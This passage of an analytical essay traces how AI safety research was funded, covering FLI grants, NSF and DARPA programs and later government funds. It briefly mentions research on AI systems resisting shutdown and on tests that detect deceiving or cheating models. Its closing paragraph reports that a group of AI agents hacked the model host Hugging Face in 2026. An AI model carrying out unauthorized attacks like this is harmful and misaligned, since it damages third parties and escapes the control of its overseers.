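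In early 2017 AI Impacts warned of a possible "funding cliff" when the first academic grants ended in 2018. FLI could not have prevented one alone, because its first round had provided an average of $2.2 million a year and its second provided only about $700,000 a year if the teams spread the money over three years. But Open Philanthropy's first grant to CHAI and its 2017 grants to three machine-learning groups together came to about $2.4 million a year. That was enough to replace the first round's annual total, though the grants did not fund every team whose money was running out.

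FLI still makes grants, though research is no longer its main priority. Its grants for 2025 totaled $7.08 million, more than the whole 2015 round and equal to about 1% of what the funders on Manifund's list gave that year. Its PhD fellowship is on hold, and its only program open to applicants in November 2026 pays people who make online content about AI safety.

### The NSF letter

The clearest link between the early safety effort and government funding is a call for proposals that Stuart Russell helped to shape, NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* of 28 August 2015. In it, NSF invited research on systems that "recognize their own limits, accurately predict their own breakdown, and act appropriately". The letter listed measures of uncertainty, self-diagnosis, self-repair, and ways to ensure that a system behaves as intended after deployment, and it also mentioned systems that modify themselves.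 These topics are close to those in the research priorities document that had circulated in January.

However, the letter came with no new money. The NSF described it as "neither a special competition nor a new program", and applicants competed with everyone else for the existing budget of its Robust Intelligence program. The letter mainly told researchers that such proposals were welcome.

AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* puts 2015 spending by the NSF division that ran the program at $194.58 million. If the letter had moved 1% of this toward safety, that would have been about $1.9 million a year, more than FLI's 24 computer science projects received. No evidence shows that it moved that much.

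### DARPA's explainable AI program

The case for a link with DARPA's program on AI that explains its decisions is weaker, because Open Philanthropy only suspected a link. The timing fits, since Gunning, Vorm and colleagues recalled in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021) that DARPA planned the program in 2015 and that research began in 2017. They also remembered the popular press being full of speculation about superintelligence and an AI apocalypse.

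But DARPA had a strong reason of its own for the program, because deep learning was making systems more accurate while making their decisions harder to understand. Gunning and Aha described two kinds of military user in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. An intelligence analyst needs to know why a system recommended investigating an activity, and a person in charge of an autonomous vehicle needs to know when to rely on it. DARPA chose 11 teams to build explainable systems and another to study the psychology of explanation.

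These needs would have existed even if Musk had given nothing. The program's managers do not seem to have regarded it as preparation for superintelligence, since by 2021 they were calling the AI apocalypse "a distant curiosity". Still, the program funded research that matters for safety. Its teams ran studies with about 12,700 participants and found that making a system explain itself sometimes improved its performance. The present evidence does not support crediting FLI for this research.

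### Later government programs

In 2023, NSF partnered with two private safety donors, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, on *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a call for research on guaranteeing the safety of systems that learn. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million toward it, and NSF announced awards of $10.9 million. NSF was now paying for work close to what Russell had doubted it would fund, though a private donor shared the cost.

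By 2026 the US government had safety programs that did not depend on such donors. One is *AI Forge*, which DARPA runs with the NSF to support university research on interpretability (working out what happens inside an AI system), control, and resistance to attack. Its organizers received nearly 130 responses when they asked for ideas. Each award in its second cycle is for about $1.5 million over one year, more than FLI's 24 computer science projects together received in an average year.

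DARPA (2026) traces the program to the White House's AI Action Plan and gives its purpose as national security. The program's research problems came partly from a January workshop with eight leading AI companies. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a separate fund of over £27 million for alignment research, with contributions from foundations and from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Militaries and companies that want to use AI now fund work on research problems that FLI funded in 2015, whatever they think about superintelligence.

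### Did the early grants supply the people and the respectability?

The best evidence that the early grants mattered comes from 2016, when FLI's projects accounted for most of the increase in spending. The grants gave professors at well-known universities a reason to work on safety and let them pay students to help. Several of the investigators stayed in the field, and some people from the first projects now influence who else gets funding. Percy Liang, for example, advises Schmidt Sciences' program on trustworthy AI. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who worked on Evans's project, is a donor to Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round.

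The effect of the early grants is hard to isolate because several of the most important people were already interested in safety and a lot happened at once. The 2016 events listed in *Timeline of AI safety* include Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI a focus area, the launch of CHAI, the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the expansion of OpenAI's safety work. Only some of these were connected to FLI's grants. AI Impacts dates the field's growth from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out the year before FLI's first grants.

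It is even harder to credit the grants with making AI safety respectable. The book, the Puerto Rico conference and the open letter came before the grants, and they changed Holden Karnofsky's mind and led the NSF to Russell. The grants probably had the smaller but useful effect of reinforcing this change, by showing that a researcher could work on safety and still get funded.

### Would deep learning have created the field anyway?

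Companies were paying for safety research by 2015, before most of FLI's grantees had started. They had practical reasons, since a product that behaves unpredictably is hard to sell. Current research subjects also suggest that technology drove the growth. Two of the largest categories in the 2025 count are interpretability and the safety of large language models, and no large language models existed when FLI chose its projects. The count's graphs show slow growth until about 2020 and fast growth afterwards, as language models became useful. But the count assigns each organization its present staff for every year it has existed, so the graphs mostly show when today's organizations began.

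Commercial need does not explain everything companies study, though. A company that sells a chatbot has to stop it from insulting customers, but has much less reason to ask whether a future system would resist being shut down, a question Russell and MIRI were working on before companies had safety teams. When companies became interested, they hired people who had already thought about the problem, including Paul Christiano.

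The number of safety researchers has not kept up with the AI industry, which suggests that progress in AI does not automatically produce them. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, while the number of technical safety staff in the whole field only doubled between 2022 and 2025. Even without the early donors and researchers, deep learning would very probably have produced a large field concerned with making AI reliable. But it is doubtful that this field would have paid as much attention to losing control of AI, and the early donors and researchers probably made a difference there.

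### Did later and larger grants do most of the work?

The obvious reason to credit the later grants with the field's survival is their size. Coefficient Giving commits $1 billion a year, which matches the entire 2015 round every two and a half days. It funds much of the field outside companies, and its predecessor's university grants came just as FLI's were running out. If FLI's grants to 37 projects had been the last large donation to AI safety, many of the investigators would have had to return to other subjects by 2019.

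The early grants may have helped bring in the later money, since Open Philanthropy ranked AI higher after joining the 2015 round. But Karnofsky had several other reasons for this decision and would probably have made it without the round, perhaps a little later.

Large donors also need capable people to give to. Coefficient Giving says that a shortage of its own staff is the main limit on its impact, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. Experienced researchers are therefore more valuable now than one would guess from the small grants that supported them. In 2018 Irving was one of a few people working on how to supervise AI systems more capable than their judges, and few people could lead a $160 million alignment organization today without that kind of experience.

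The value of a head start depends on what makes the field grow. The number of technical staff doubled in the three years after 2022, which is growth of 26% a year. Suppose the early grants put the field one year ahead. If the field grows because each researcher trains and recruits others, it would have had about 475 technical staff in 2025 without the grants, instead of 600. If it grows because donors and companies react to the latest AI systems, most of the 125 additional people would have joined anyway.

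The second possibility fits the evidence better, since staff and funding have both grown fastest in the years when AI improved most visibly. The early money therefore explains only a small part of the field's present size, but it probably explains more about who leads the field and which problems they took up first.

### Did a bigger field make AI safer?

Staff and budgets don't measure how much safer the field's work has made AI. Some people think the field has grown a great deal but still done too little. Coefficient Giving, which has funded more of the field than anyone else, wrote in September 2026 that transformative AI may arrive soon and that "the world isn't ready for it". FLI had already complained in 2017 that most of the new effort went into short-term problems. Some of the field's work, such as training from human feedback, may also have sped up the development of the systems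 it was meant to make safe.

The strongest reply is that nobody knows how much worse things would be without the field. Safety researchers developed many of the tests that reveal when a model is deceiving people or cheating, and governments now draw on their work. But this reply is hard to check, and people could make it however badly things went.

A recent incident supports both views. Over several days in 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, helped investigate the attack independently. In 2015 hardly any outside researchers could have done that. Still, more than ten years of safety research had either not given OpenAI a way to prevent the attack or given it one that it did not use.
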